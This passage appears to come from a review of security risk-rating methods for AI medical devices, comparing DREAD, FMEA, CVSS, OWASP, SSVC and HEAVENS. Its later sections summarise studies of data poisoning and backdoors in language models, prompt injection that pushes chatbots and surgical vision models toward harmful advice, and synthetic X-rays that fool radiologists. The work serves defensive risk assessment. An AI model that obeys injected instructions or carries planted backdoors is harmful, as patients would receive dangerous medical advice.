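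A summary is also a poor record of the manufacturer's security analysis. Its main purpose is usually to explain why the FDA cleared the device, often by comparing it with an older one, while the threat model and the security risk report belong to the confidential application. A manufacturer may have good reason not to publish a list of its device's weaknesses. For a cyber device submitted since section 524B took effect, a summary that does not mention security almost certainly omits security material that the FDA received. The percentages therefore measure how much patients, hospitals and researchers can find out, not how many manufacturers skipped the analysis or did it badly.

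## Which factors does each method include, and do shared names mean the same thing?

Elnawawy and colleagues compared DREAD, STRIDE, FMEA and CVSS in a table with a column for each of five risk factors. They added one more row, "Other Works", for everything else.

| Method | Damage | Exploitability | Affected users | Detectability | Ease of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
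| STRIDE | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| FMEA | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| CVSS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Other Works | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

By this count, DREAD covers the most factors and STRIDE the fewest, and none of the methods covers ease of mitigation. The table has no column for reproducibility, which Elnawawy and colleagues list among DREAD's five ratings. Including it would have put DREAD further ahead.

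The comparison table comes with no criteria for a "yes" and no reasons for individual cells, so the only way to check it is to compare each cell with the method's own specification. FMEA's row passes this check. The "no" under exploitability is right because FMEA's occurrence rating doesn't cover how easily an attacker could cause a failure. The rows for STRIDE, CVSS and DREAD each have at least one cell that is wrong or depends on what counts as covering a factor.

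### The disputed cells for STRIDE and CVSS

STRIDE presumably gets its "yes" for damage because its categories name kinds of harm, such as a loss of integrity or availability. But an analyst who uses STRIDE doesn't rate how bad the harm is, so outages of a step counter and an insulin system are both classed as denial of service. If naming harms were enough for a "yes", STRIDE would also deserve one for mitigation, because Elnawawy and colleagues write that it offers countermeasures for its six types of attack. But a list of countermeasures doesn't show how hard they are to apply.

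The "no" for CVSS under ease of mitigation is wrong for version 3.1. Elnawawy and colleagues count "available remediation levels" as part of ease of mitigation, and CVSS 3.1 has an optional Remediation Level metric with the values official fix, temporary fix, workaround and unavailable. In CERT/CC's *Remediation Level*, a workaround is an unofficial solution, such as a patch users wrote themselves. "Unavailable" includes cases where a solution exists but nobody can apply it, as might happen with an old scanner.

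Remediation Level has little effect on the CVSS score, because even an official fix lowers it by no more than 5%. Elnawawy and colleagues also want to know who is responsible for the remedy. Remediation Level indicates this only roughly, by separating official fixes from unofficial ones. The closest metric in version 4.0, Vulnerability Response Effort, doesn't affect the score at all.

Whether CVSS covers the number of affected users also depends on the version. The contents list of *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, a guide to version 2, includes Target Distribution, a metric for the share of an organisation's systems that a flaw could affect. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, so the "no" is correct for that version. Version 4.0 has the optional Automatable and Value Density metrics, which again do not affect the score.

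The "yes" for CVSS under damage is correct for systems. For patients it holds only if someone fills in the optional Environmental metrics.

### Discoverability is not detectability

The most serious error in Elnawawy and colleagues' table is the "yes" for DREAD under detectability. They define this factor as how easy a vulnerability is to detect, with easier detection meaning lower risk. But the last letter of DREAD stands for discoverability by an attacker, the term they correctly use when describing the method, and a flaw that is easier to find gets a higher risk rating.

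An analyst using DREAD has to give a flaw a higher score if it is easy to find. But easy discovery can also reduce risk, because flaws that outsiders can easily find are often easy for the manufacturer to find too, and the manufacturer can repair them before anyone attacks.

Other security writers also confuse finding a vulnerability with noticing an attack. Sheik, Maple and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, define DREAD's discoverability as the attack's "discoverability inside the system", which sounds more like a defender noticing an intrusion. OWASP, the software security organisation, uses "detectability" in its Top 10 list of web application risks to mean how easily an attacker can find a vulnerability. Its *Top 10 2013 Note About Risks* (2013) counts detectability among the factors that make an attack likely. A reviewer who posts as planetlevel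 complained that most of the detectability entries in a draft of the list were about noticing attacks, for example through logging, when they should have been about finding vulnerabilities.

The confusion can reverse a ranking. Suppose two attacks on glucose monitors could each kill one patient. In one, the attacker uses an obscure flaw and sends plausible readings that nobody questions. In the other, the attacker uses a flaw described on a public website and sends absurd readings that set off an alarm. The ratings below are invented and differ only in discoverability and detection.

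| Rating | Obscure flaw, plausible readings | Well-known flaw, absurd readings |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users | 10, 8, 6, 1 | 10, 8, 6, 1 |
| DREAD: discoverability | 1 | 10 |
| **DREAD mean** | **5.2** | **7.0** |
| FMEA: severity, occurrence | 10, 3 | 10, 3 |
| FMEA: detection | 9 | 2 |
| **FMEA risk priority number** | **270** | **60** |

DREAD ranks the well-known flaw higher, while FMEA scores the obscure, stealthy attack more than four times as high. Neither ranking is wrong, because DREAD accounts for how few attackers will find the obscure flaw and FMEA for the fact that nobody will stop the attack once it has begun.

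The methods disagree here because the stealthy attack happens to use the obscure flaw. The discoverability and detection ratings would both be high if an attacker used a well-known Bluetooth flaw to send plausible readings, and both would be low if ransomware arrived through an unknown flaw.

Misreading discoverability as detectability is a worse problem, because an attack's stealth then lowers its risk score. The analyst asks how easily someone would discover the attack, decides that nobody would, and enters a 1. A team could easily make this mistake if it relies on the published table and uses DREAD for its supposed coverage of detectability.

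### Three events called "detection"

It helps to separate three events that people call detection or discovery.

| Event | Example in a diabetes system | Effect on risk if it is easy | Where analysts rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker finds the flaw | Someone reads about a weakness in the monitor's Bluetooth link | Higher | DREAD, OWASP's method |
| A defender sees the attack | The cloud server's logs show an unknown login | Lower | OWASP's method; FMEA, if the team counts monitoring as a control |
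| A clinician or patient notices the wrong output | The app shows very high glucose, but the patient feels well and does a finger-prick test | Lower | FMEA |

The defender and the clinician can have very different chances of noticing the same attack. Electromagnetic interference near a sensor may leave no trace in any security log, but a nurse might still doubt the reading. Server logs may record an intruder tampering with training data, while the clinicians who use the retrained model see only ordinary-looking predictions. FMEA has one detection rating for both, so a team has to decide how much good server monitoring makes up for an output that nobody can check.

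Timing matters as well. A log that someone reviews on Monday does not help a patient who received the wrong dose on Saturday.

STRIDE's repudiation category comes close to this subject. Sheik and colleagues define repudiation as removing traces of activity from log files, but STRIDE has no rating for it.

### Rating discovery and detection separately

In the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, written for web applications, an analyst rates up to 16 factors from 0 to 9. Separate factors cover how easily an attacker can discover a vulnerability and how likely the defender is to detect an exploit.

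| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Skill level, motive, opportunity, size of the group |
| Vulnerability | Ease of discovery, ease of exploit, awareness, intrusion detection |
| Technical impact | Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability |
| Business impact | Financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance, privacy violation |

Likelihood is the mean of the eight attacker and vulnerability factors. Impact is usually the mean of the four business factors, but analysts who know too little about the business use the four technical factors instead. Means below 3 are low, those from 3 to just under 6 are medium, and those of 6 or more are high. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into one severity level.

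OWASP's method rates ease of discovery from 1 (practically impossible) to 9 (automated tools available) and intrusion detection from 1 (the application actively detects attacks) to 9 (it keeps no log). A higher rating means more risk on both scales. Because the method includes these factors, the "no" under detectability for "Other Works" is wrong, at least if that row covers all remaining methods.

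However, both ratings go into the same mean, so they can cancel out. A flaw rated 1 for discovery and 9 for detection has the same likelihood as one with those ratings reversed, if everything else is equal. The two glucose attacks above would have about the same likelihood. OWASP's detection scale also covers only what the application detects or records. A plausible false reading that arrives through the normal channel may look like any other reading in the log, even to a reviewer.

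OWASP's impact factors suit hospitals poorly. In one example, OWASP rates the overall severity as low, despite a technical impact of 7.25, because the business impact is only 2.25 and matters more. A device manufacturer using these factors would count a patient's death only through its effects on money, reputation and compliance. But OWASP encourages organisations to add their own factors and suggests loss of life for military software, so a medical team could add it too.

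The number of people affected and the cost of a repair have only a small part in the method. The analyst counts affected people when scoring privacy violations, from 3 for one individual to 9 for millions, but not for injuries. Repair cost is used in the financial scale, where damage below that cost gets a 1, and in OWASP's advice on deciding what to fix, which warns against spending $100,000 to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year.

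### People, missions and remedies in SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* presents separate trees for software suppliers, organisations that use the software, and coordinators such as CERT/CC, which handles vulnerability reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) has its own tree, based on five values.

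| Value | Choices |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; public proof of concept; active attacks |
| Technical impact | Partial or total control of the vulnerable component |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can reliably automate every step from reconnaissance to exploitation |
| Mission prevalence | Whether the component is minimal, supporting or essential to an organisation's mission |
| Public well-being | Minimal, material or irreversible harm |

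The tree leads to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Track means the flaw needs no action now, and Act means the organisation's leadership should get involved and repair it as soon as possible.

A decision tree avoids averaging, but one value can still limit the result. If nobody has attacked a flaw or published a way to do so, and an attacker could not automate the attack, the decision never goes beyond Track*, which means closer monitoring and a repair on the normal schedule, even if the attack could kill many people. CISA tells analysts to reassess when new information appears. This is reasonable for an agency that handles a constant flow of vulnerabilities, but it may not protect a patient if the attacker has kept the method private.

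The well-being value covers physical, environmental, financial and psychological harm. Physical harm counts as irreversible only if "multiple fatalities" are likely or the physical system itself is likely to be lost. A single death therefore seems to count as material harm, along with injury and physical distress. Material harm gets a high combined rating if the component is essential to an organisation's mission and a medium rating otherwise, so the same lethal flaw might rate higher in a hospital pump than in a home app.

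CERT/CC's safety scale does distinguish one death (critical) from several (catastrophic). The number of victims has no further effect on it.

SSVC also covers part of detectability. In CERT/CC's decision tree for organisations that use software, exposure can be small, controlled or open. For a defence to make exposure "controlled", it has to interrupt the attack reliably, so someone has to detect the attack reliably and in time to respond. Few methods include this timing condition.

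CISA has the most useful description of ease of mitigation. The analyst notes whether a remedy is available, whether it is an official fix or a workaround, and how difficult the change is. Difficulty is high if any of these applies:

- The system has no integrated update process.
- The repair requires exceptional downtime.
- The system would work below an acceptable level afterwards.
- Regulation may prevent the repair.

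All four could apply to a medical device, but CISA states that mitigation status does not change the decision in its tree. This may be sensible, because a difficult repair can raise or lower a flaw's priority. A flaw that nobody can fix stays dangerous for longer, which is a reason to treat the risk as higher, but a hospital with limited staff might start with the flaws it can fix this week.

CISA's guidance on combining vulnerabilities only partly fits the case of the glucose meter and the phone, as does the CVSS rule for chains. In CISA's example, one flaw lets an attacker read sensitive information remotely, which helps the attacker reach and exploit a more severe flaw in the same product. An analyst can consider this when deciding whether the attack is automatable. In the glucose meter case, however, the phone's data don't make the attack easier to automate.

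### Predicting attacks and rating their feasibility

FMEA's occurrence rating has little basis when the failure is an attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) replaces such guesses with a statistical prediction. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, for a vulnerability with a published CVE entry, EPSS gives the probability that someone will exploit it within 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates this probability daily from about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases and threat reports.

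EPSS predicts attacks anywhere, not an attack on a particular pump or patient, and an attacker who targets one person would hardly appear in its data. It therefore contradicts the FDA's view that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling less than it seems to. CERT/CC criticises the EPSS process as opaque and dependent on donated data that could stop at any time, and insists that users need to know exactly what event the probability refers to. EPSS does not measure harm, and a clinical model's tendency to accept false readings usually has no CVE entry, so it would have no EPSS score.

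The car industry rates how feasible an attack is without predicting whether anyone will try it. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's security standard, as setting out high-level principles for this work. Companies can choose their own detailed method. One option is HEAVENS, which predates the standard. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Cybersecurity Requirements Management in the Automotive Domain*, explain that analysts using HEAVENS identify threats with STRIDE, then rate the threat level and the impact level to get a security level.

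Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, updated the method to comply with ISO/SAE 21434. The analyst rates each path an attacker could take on the same four scales that Puder and colleagues used for their operating table:

| What the attack needs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Multiple experts | Expert | Proficient | Layman |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | Sensitive | Restricted | Public |
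| Window of opportunity | Small | Medium | Large | Unlimited |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | Bespoke | Specialized | Standard |

The window of opportunity depends on how close the attacker has to be and how long the target is exposed. If the target is always exposed, an attacker within Bluetooth range has a large window, and one who can reach it over the internet has an unlimited window.

Elnawawy and colleagues object that general-purpose methods assess components in isolation. Rating whole paths partly addresses this, because a path can run from the phone through the glucose readings to an overdose. Lautenbach and colleagues admit that rating whole paths makes the analysis much slower.

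ISO/SAE 21434 divides impact into four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. It puts the road user first, partly so that different companies reach similar results. In medicine, the patient would take the road user's place. HEAVENS 2.0 scores each category 0, 1, 10 or 100 and takes a weighted mean, which brings back some of the problems with averaging. With equal weights, the maximum score for safety and 0 for everything else gives 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25, which is only "major" because "severe" starts at 0.45. If safety has ten times the weight of each other category, the same scores give 1,000 ÷ 1,300 = 0.77, which is "severe".

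Lautenbach and colleagues say that HEAVENS 2.0 would suit medical devices after minor adjustments. They cite industrial applications as proof, but those are not public.

### Skill, size and damage

Like "detection", "skill" means different things in different methods. In OWASP's method, the analyst rates how skilled the expected attackers are, so a high rating raises the likelihood, whereas in HEAVENS 2.0 the analyst rates how much expertise the attack requires, so an attack that only experts can carry out gets a low rating. People have long argued about OWASP's skill scale, and OWASP mentions the debate at the top of its description. "Size" is also easy to misread, because in OWASP's method it means the number of potential attackers, not victims.

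"Damage" is a bigger problem in medicine, because the methods measure damage to different things. A CVSS Base score covers damage to computer systems, and OWASP's business factors cover damage to a company. Hospital FMEA teams, and manufacturers that follow ISO 14971, normally rate harm to the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues give both CVSS and FMEA a "yes" for damage, although the same event could be a changed number in a database under CVSS and a fatal dose under FMEA.

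### A corrected table

In the table below, "scored" means the analyst normally rates the factor and the rating can change the result. "Partly" means the method names or records the factor, rates only part of it, or counts it only in an optional step. Damage includes harm to patients, and detectability includes detection by the defender and by the clinician.

With CVSS taken as version 3.1, four of the 20 cells for the original methods change. DREAD loses detectability, STRIDE and CVSS drop to partial credit for damage, and CVSS gains partial credit for ease of mitigation. The table also has new columns for reproducibility and discoverability. CVSS gets partial credit for reproducibility because some of its difficulty metrics cover conditions that can make an attack fail. SSVC also gets partial credit for reproducibility because the analyst has to judge whether an attacker can automate the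 attack reliably.

| Method | Damage | Exploitability | Reproducibility | Discoverability | Detectability | Affected users | Ease of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Absent | Scored | Absent |
| STRIDE | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| FMEA | Scored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Scored | Absent | Absent |
| CVSS 3.1 | Partly | Scored | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
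| CVSS 4.0 | Partly | Scored | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| ISO 14971 with the FDA's approach | Scored | Scored | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Partly | Scored | Absent | Scored | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| SSVC | Scored | Scored | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EPSS | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
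| HEAVENS 2.0 (ISO/SAE 21434) | Scored | Scored | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. CVSS would be marked "scored" for damage if only computer systems mattered, and OWASP's method would be marked "scored" for detectability if no clinician were involved. HEAVENS 2.0 is marked "partly" for discoverability because an attacker who needs confidential product knowledge will probably also have trouble finding the flaw, but the need for that knowledge could be counted under exploitability alone. The ISO 14971 row combines a safety standard with the FDA's security guidance, and a manufacturer that followed only the standard would have no rating for exploitability.

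## What has been measured about each factor for attacks on clinical models?

Most of the evidence for scoring these factors on clinical models comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers have altered mammograms, hidden instructions in medical conversations and corrupted training data, then counted how often the attack worked or how often a doctor noticed. They mostly tested research models and general-purpose language models, not authorised devices. The success rates they report are fairly reliable, but they have hardly measured harm to patients, even though nearly every risk analysis method includes damage as a factor.

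### Exploitability of devices on the market

Mitra and colleagues follow up the survey of 20 authorised devices by Elnawawy and colleagues with a table of 15 devices. It lists published attacks on similar algorithms and known flaws in the equipment around each device. They classify 11 of the 15 as susceptible to false data injection, with consequences ranging from loss of sight to death. These appear to be the devices for which they could cite a specific flaw in a peripheral device, a phone or an online service. For the other four, which include a spirometer and a test for brain injury, the table lists only a type of connection, such as Bluetooth or the internet.

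"Susceptible" here means that there is a published flaw in a connected product and a published attack on a similar algorithm. Elnawawy and colleagues did not attack the devices, and they had to guess the algorithm for eight of the 15, including all five diabetes devices. The figure of 11 out of 15 is not an estimate of the share of all authorised devices at risk, because they chose devices to cover many specialties and uses and left out those with too little public information.

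The evidence on flaws in the peripherals is the stronger half because anyone can look the flaws up. The table marks a remotely exploitable flaw for five devices: a mammogram reader, a system that finds lesions during endoscopy, a monitor for spinal surgery and two retinal imaging systems. The only flaws marked for a heart rhythm analyser and a prostate cancer tool require local access, which lowers their exploitability.

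### How much training data an attacker has to corrupt

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The effect was modest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which summarises the experiment, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

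The number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than their percentage of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes attempts to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in general language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which trained on about 22 times as much text. Developers therefore can't rely on a bigger collection to dilute the poison. However, this backdoor only made the models stop giving useful output. Teaching a model to give believable but false medical advice might take more documents.

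*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, at a cost of about $60. It also describes an experiment on a system that looks up documents before it answers, in which five planted documents per question misled the system more than 90% of the time. Neither example is medical, but a clinical model built on web data, or one that searches outside sources, could have the same weakness.

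Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, seems to be harder to poison. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers to real patient notes and varied the share of harmful answers. The attack became more effective as that share grew. For recommendations of unnecessary CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Anyone who can corrupt that much of a hospital's fine-tuning data is probably an insider or already controls the system that stores it.

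The tasks differ, which may explain much of the gap. A backdoor only has to work when its trigger appears, whereas Yang and colleagues wanted the model to give bad advice about patients in general. An analyst who rates the exploitability of poisoning therefore needs to know where the training data came from and what the attacker wants the model to do. A single rating for "data poisoning" would cover both a stranger who edits web pages and an employee who rewrites most of a hospital's dataset.

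### Why exploitability ratings age

In 2021, altering a medical image convincingly required specialists. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) built their own image generators for *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, using mammograms from 1,284 women. They worked at reduced resolution because generators of this type tend to fail on larger images.

Five years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image models to make chest X-rays showing four diseases (*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*). They gave each model a text description, sometimes with a normal X-ray as a starting point, and did not have to train a model themselves. The task differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who added or removed cancerous tissue in existing images, but the skill required has clearly fallen. The exploitability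 rating would rise from 2.5 (advanced technical skills) to 5 (available attack tools) on the DREAD anchors that Huang and colleagues used.

A forger still has to get the image into the hospital's system. AI systems that find and exploit software flaws make this easier too, and they can help attack any peripheral device that runs software. A rating from a scanner's premarket review could therefore be too low for most of the scanner's life.

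When better tools reduce the expertise an attack requires, a team that uses DREAD or HEAVENS 2.0 has to repeat its rating. A CVSS Base score changes little, because scorers already assume a knowledgeable attacker.

### How reliably attacks on language models work

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran one of the larger tests of repeated attacks. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks a language model for help, for example with nausea in pregnancy. Hidden instructions pushed the model towards a harmful recommendation, sometimes citing invented studies or guidelines. They ran each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on each of three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

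The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without it, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in four of 108. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the harmful advice persisted in 75 of the attacked conversations. At least 27 successful attacks had stopped working by then, so a reproducibility rating depends on when the analyst measures success. The earlier figure matters more for patients who act at once, and the later one for those who ask a follow-up question.

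Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack on three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In 14 of 15 conversations, the attack led the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The sample was small, with one scenario and five runs per model. Even five successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 100% for the success rate.

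Attacks on video give similar results. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that interpret images and text together, using 100 short clips from operations and endoscopies. The models performed eight kinds of task, such as spotting a forgotten sponge, a polyp or bleeding. The attacker's false statement appeared either in the text sent to the model or on the screen, where it was shown in a single frame or throughout the clip. The table gives the share of correct answers.

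| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | One early frame | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

Every attack lowered every model's accuracy, but the size of the drop varied widely. An attacker who controls the video for the whole operation does far more damage than one who can insert only one frame. False text could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding where there was none.

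### Random outputs and transfer to other targets

A language model may respond differently to the same attack each time because it usually picks its words partly at random, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Haiku recommended an opioid for a severe cough in two of three identical attacks, and in one of three for a similar scenario with flu symptoms. A tester who had tried the second attack only once would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

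Randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. At the follow-up question, 18 of 36 opioid conversations under attack contained mildly inappropriate advice, but so did 10 of 36 without any attack. The attack therefore accounts for about 22 percentage points of the 50% rate.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses two success rates to separate the effect of planted text from random variation. The usual rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own but wrongly after someone plants false context. This rate includes some answers that would have changed anyway. The targeted rate counts only answers that change to the exact option the attacker planted, and it stays far above its level without planted text. The tests included GPT-5.4, so the weakness is not limited to the older models in the other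 studies.

Reproducibility also includes whether an attack works on other targets. Yang and colleagues attacked models on one set of patient notes, then tried the same attacks on patient summaries from a different source, with similar results. For GPT-4o, harmful instructions raised the share of answers that recommended a dangerous drug combination from 1% to 61%, and poisoned fine-tuning raised it to 60%. The attacks also worked on most of the models. The harmful instructions mostly failed on PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model, but apparently only because it was bad at following any instructions. Poisoned fine-tuning worked on it as well as on the others.

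Newer models were not consistently safer. Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 easier to attack than Llama 2, while Zhang and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro more resistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro. A manufacturer that replaces the language model inside a product would have to test again, since the old reproducibility rating could be too high or too low.

These results provide little evidence about attacks on models that take glucose values or heart signals as input, where success is likely to vary more between patients than it does for attacks that use a hidden sentence.

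### What radiologists and cardiologists notice

In Zhou and colleagues' study, five breast radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered mammograms mixed in with real ones. The researchers then trained them on 100 pairs of real and altered images. After this training, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real mammograms, presumably because they had become more suspicious of all the images.

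Wang and colleagues asked four radiologists to tell 320 real chest X-rays from 1,280 synthetic ones. The radiologists caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images made from text alone but only 34.0% of those that started from a normal X-ray. They also disagreed a good deal about which images were fake, especially among those that started from a normal X-ray.

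Even a 7.6% false alarm rate would make this kind of checking impractical in a hospital. If one X-ray in 1,000 were a forgery (an invented figure, and probably far too high), radiologists with the same error rates as in the study would raise about 170 false alarms for every forgery they caught. They would soon stop reporting suspicious X-rays, and would then catch fewer forgeries.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries first rated the technical quality of X-rays without being told that ChatGPT had generated some of them. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned artificial images, according to *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (ReachMD, 2026). Once the radiologists knew, they sorted real from synthetic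 images with a mean accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and years of experience made no difference.

The unprompted result is the most useful for an FMEA detection rating because radiologists at work are looking for disease, not forgery. But it may understate how many fakes a hospital would notice. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally have a patient's history and earlier images, which can expose a completely different image as a fake. They consider a small change to the patient's own image harder to catch because the rest of the image still matches those records.

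There is less evidence for heart signals. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists judged whether each of 50 recordings was real or computer-generated. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers wanted to improve wearable heart monitors and were not simulating an attack. Still, if cardiologists can't recognise generated recordings when they are looking for them, a false one sent to a clinical model would probably go unnoticed.

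None of these studies measured whether clinicians reject a wrong output in time, which is what matters most to a patient. A radiologist who misses the forgery might still question a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms.

### How well software detects an attack

General-purpose language models were about as good as radiologists at recognising synthetic X-rays. According to RSNA, four models scored between 57% and 85% on X-rays generated by ChatGPT. GPT-4o, which had created the images, scored highest. On a second set of chest X-rays from a different generator, scores ranged from 52% to 89%. A specialised detector might give a hospital better results, but it would need updating as new generators appear.

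Ordinary quality tests are poor at revealing poisoned training data. Alber and colleagues found that their corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to recommend dangerous drug combinations, and it answered 80.2% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for the clean version. A manufacturer that relied on such a test to detect poisoning would therefore give the attack too low a detection rating in its FMEA.

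Checking the outputs works better. Alber and colleagues compared a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About 19% of what the check flagged was harmless, according to the precision given in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. This kind of check can catch a false claim about a drug, but not a plausible glucose reading that is wrong for a particular patient.

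Yang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned parameters of poisoned models tended to have larger maximum values. To check for this sign of poisoning, an investigator would need access to the parameters and a clean model for comparison. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually has neither.

A prompt injection may be invisible to a person. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains that an attacker can hide the instruction in invisible characters or in a file's metadata. A surgical team could read an instruction on a video screen, so Zhang and colleagues also tested overlays that imitate ordinary device information. They used ten clips that showed bleeding, with an overlay that denied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding in every clip without an attack, but its accuracy fell to 77% with the obvious overlay and to 93% with the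 disguised one. The disguise did not weaken the attack on GPT-o4-mini-high, whose accuracy was 50% with either overlay.

For some models, making the attack harder to detect also makes it less reliable. The reproducibility and detection ratings should therefore come from the same version of the attack. Rating reproducibility from the obvious overlay and detection from the disguised one would describe an attack that nobody has demonstrated.

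### Affected users and ease of mitigation

Experiments rarely measure how many patients one attack would reach, because that depends on how a hospital or manufacturer uses the model. In one real case, a ransomware attack on Elekta's shared cloud service affected over 170 facilities. For poisoning, the number of affected patients depends on who uses the corrupted data or model. Misinformation planted in a training dataset like The Pile could reach every model trained on it, while poisoned fine-tuning data affects only the products built on the fine-tuned model.

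The number of people an attack affects can depend more on its route than on its technique. In their attack on the larger models, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in a patient's browser, which would affect one person at a time. The same hidden instruction on a hospital's server could reach everyone who uses the service. The success rate doesn't measure this difference, so an analyst has to work out the number of affected users from the system diagram.

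Researchers have tested some remedies. Yang and colleagues scaled down the unusually large parameters in a poisoned Llama 3.3 model. On the unnecessary X-ray task, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 72%, but the method helped less on tasks that were easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step about the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before answering. Under attack, accuracy on clips with bleeding rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high. The false text corrupted the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion.

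For X-rays, RSNA recommends invisible watermarks and digital signatures that the equipment attaches when it takes the image. A signature would not help if an attacker had taken control of the scanner or misled a camera with infrared light, because the equipment would then sign false data.

These experiments test how well a remedy works, which is only part of ease of mitigation. They do not measure how long a manufacturer needs to retrain a model and get it back into hospitals, or how often hospitals install the new version. Planted text also poses a more basic problem, because a model that ignored all supplied context would be safer from this attack but much less useful to a doctor. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, false context misled the models, but true context raised every model's accuracy above 88%.

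### Wrong answers and actual harm

Most studies measure damage as a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues' altered mammograms changed the model's diagnosis in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer made the model classify the image as healthy in 42 of 44 cases, while adding them produced a false alarm in 209 of 319. A missed cancer is usually worse for the patient than an unnecessary follow-up test, so the more harmful attack was also the more reliable. However, the model was weak even before the attack, detecting only 44 of 74 cancers in the genuine images.

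A better model might not have helped. If someone has removed the tumour from an image, "healthy" is a reasonable reading of what remains, and the model made its distinctions more accurately on the altered images than on the real ones. This kind of harm comes from the false image, and a radiologist who trusts it could make the same mistake.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, five clinicians agreed on a level of possible harm for each scenario before looking at success rates. The levels ranged from moderate (an ineffective remedy that delays proper care) to extremely high (such as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy). The published totals for the two upper levels do not match the study's own list of scenarios and appear to be swapped. With that correction, the attack succeeded in all 27 conversations at the moderate level, 33 of 36 at the high level and 42 of 45 at the extremely high level,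 so it worked almost as often when the advice could be fatal.

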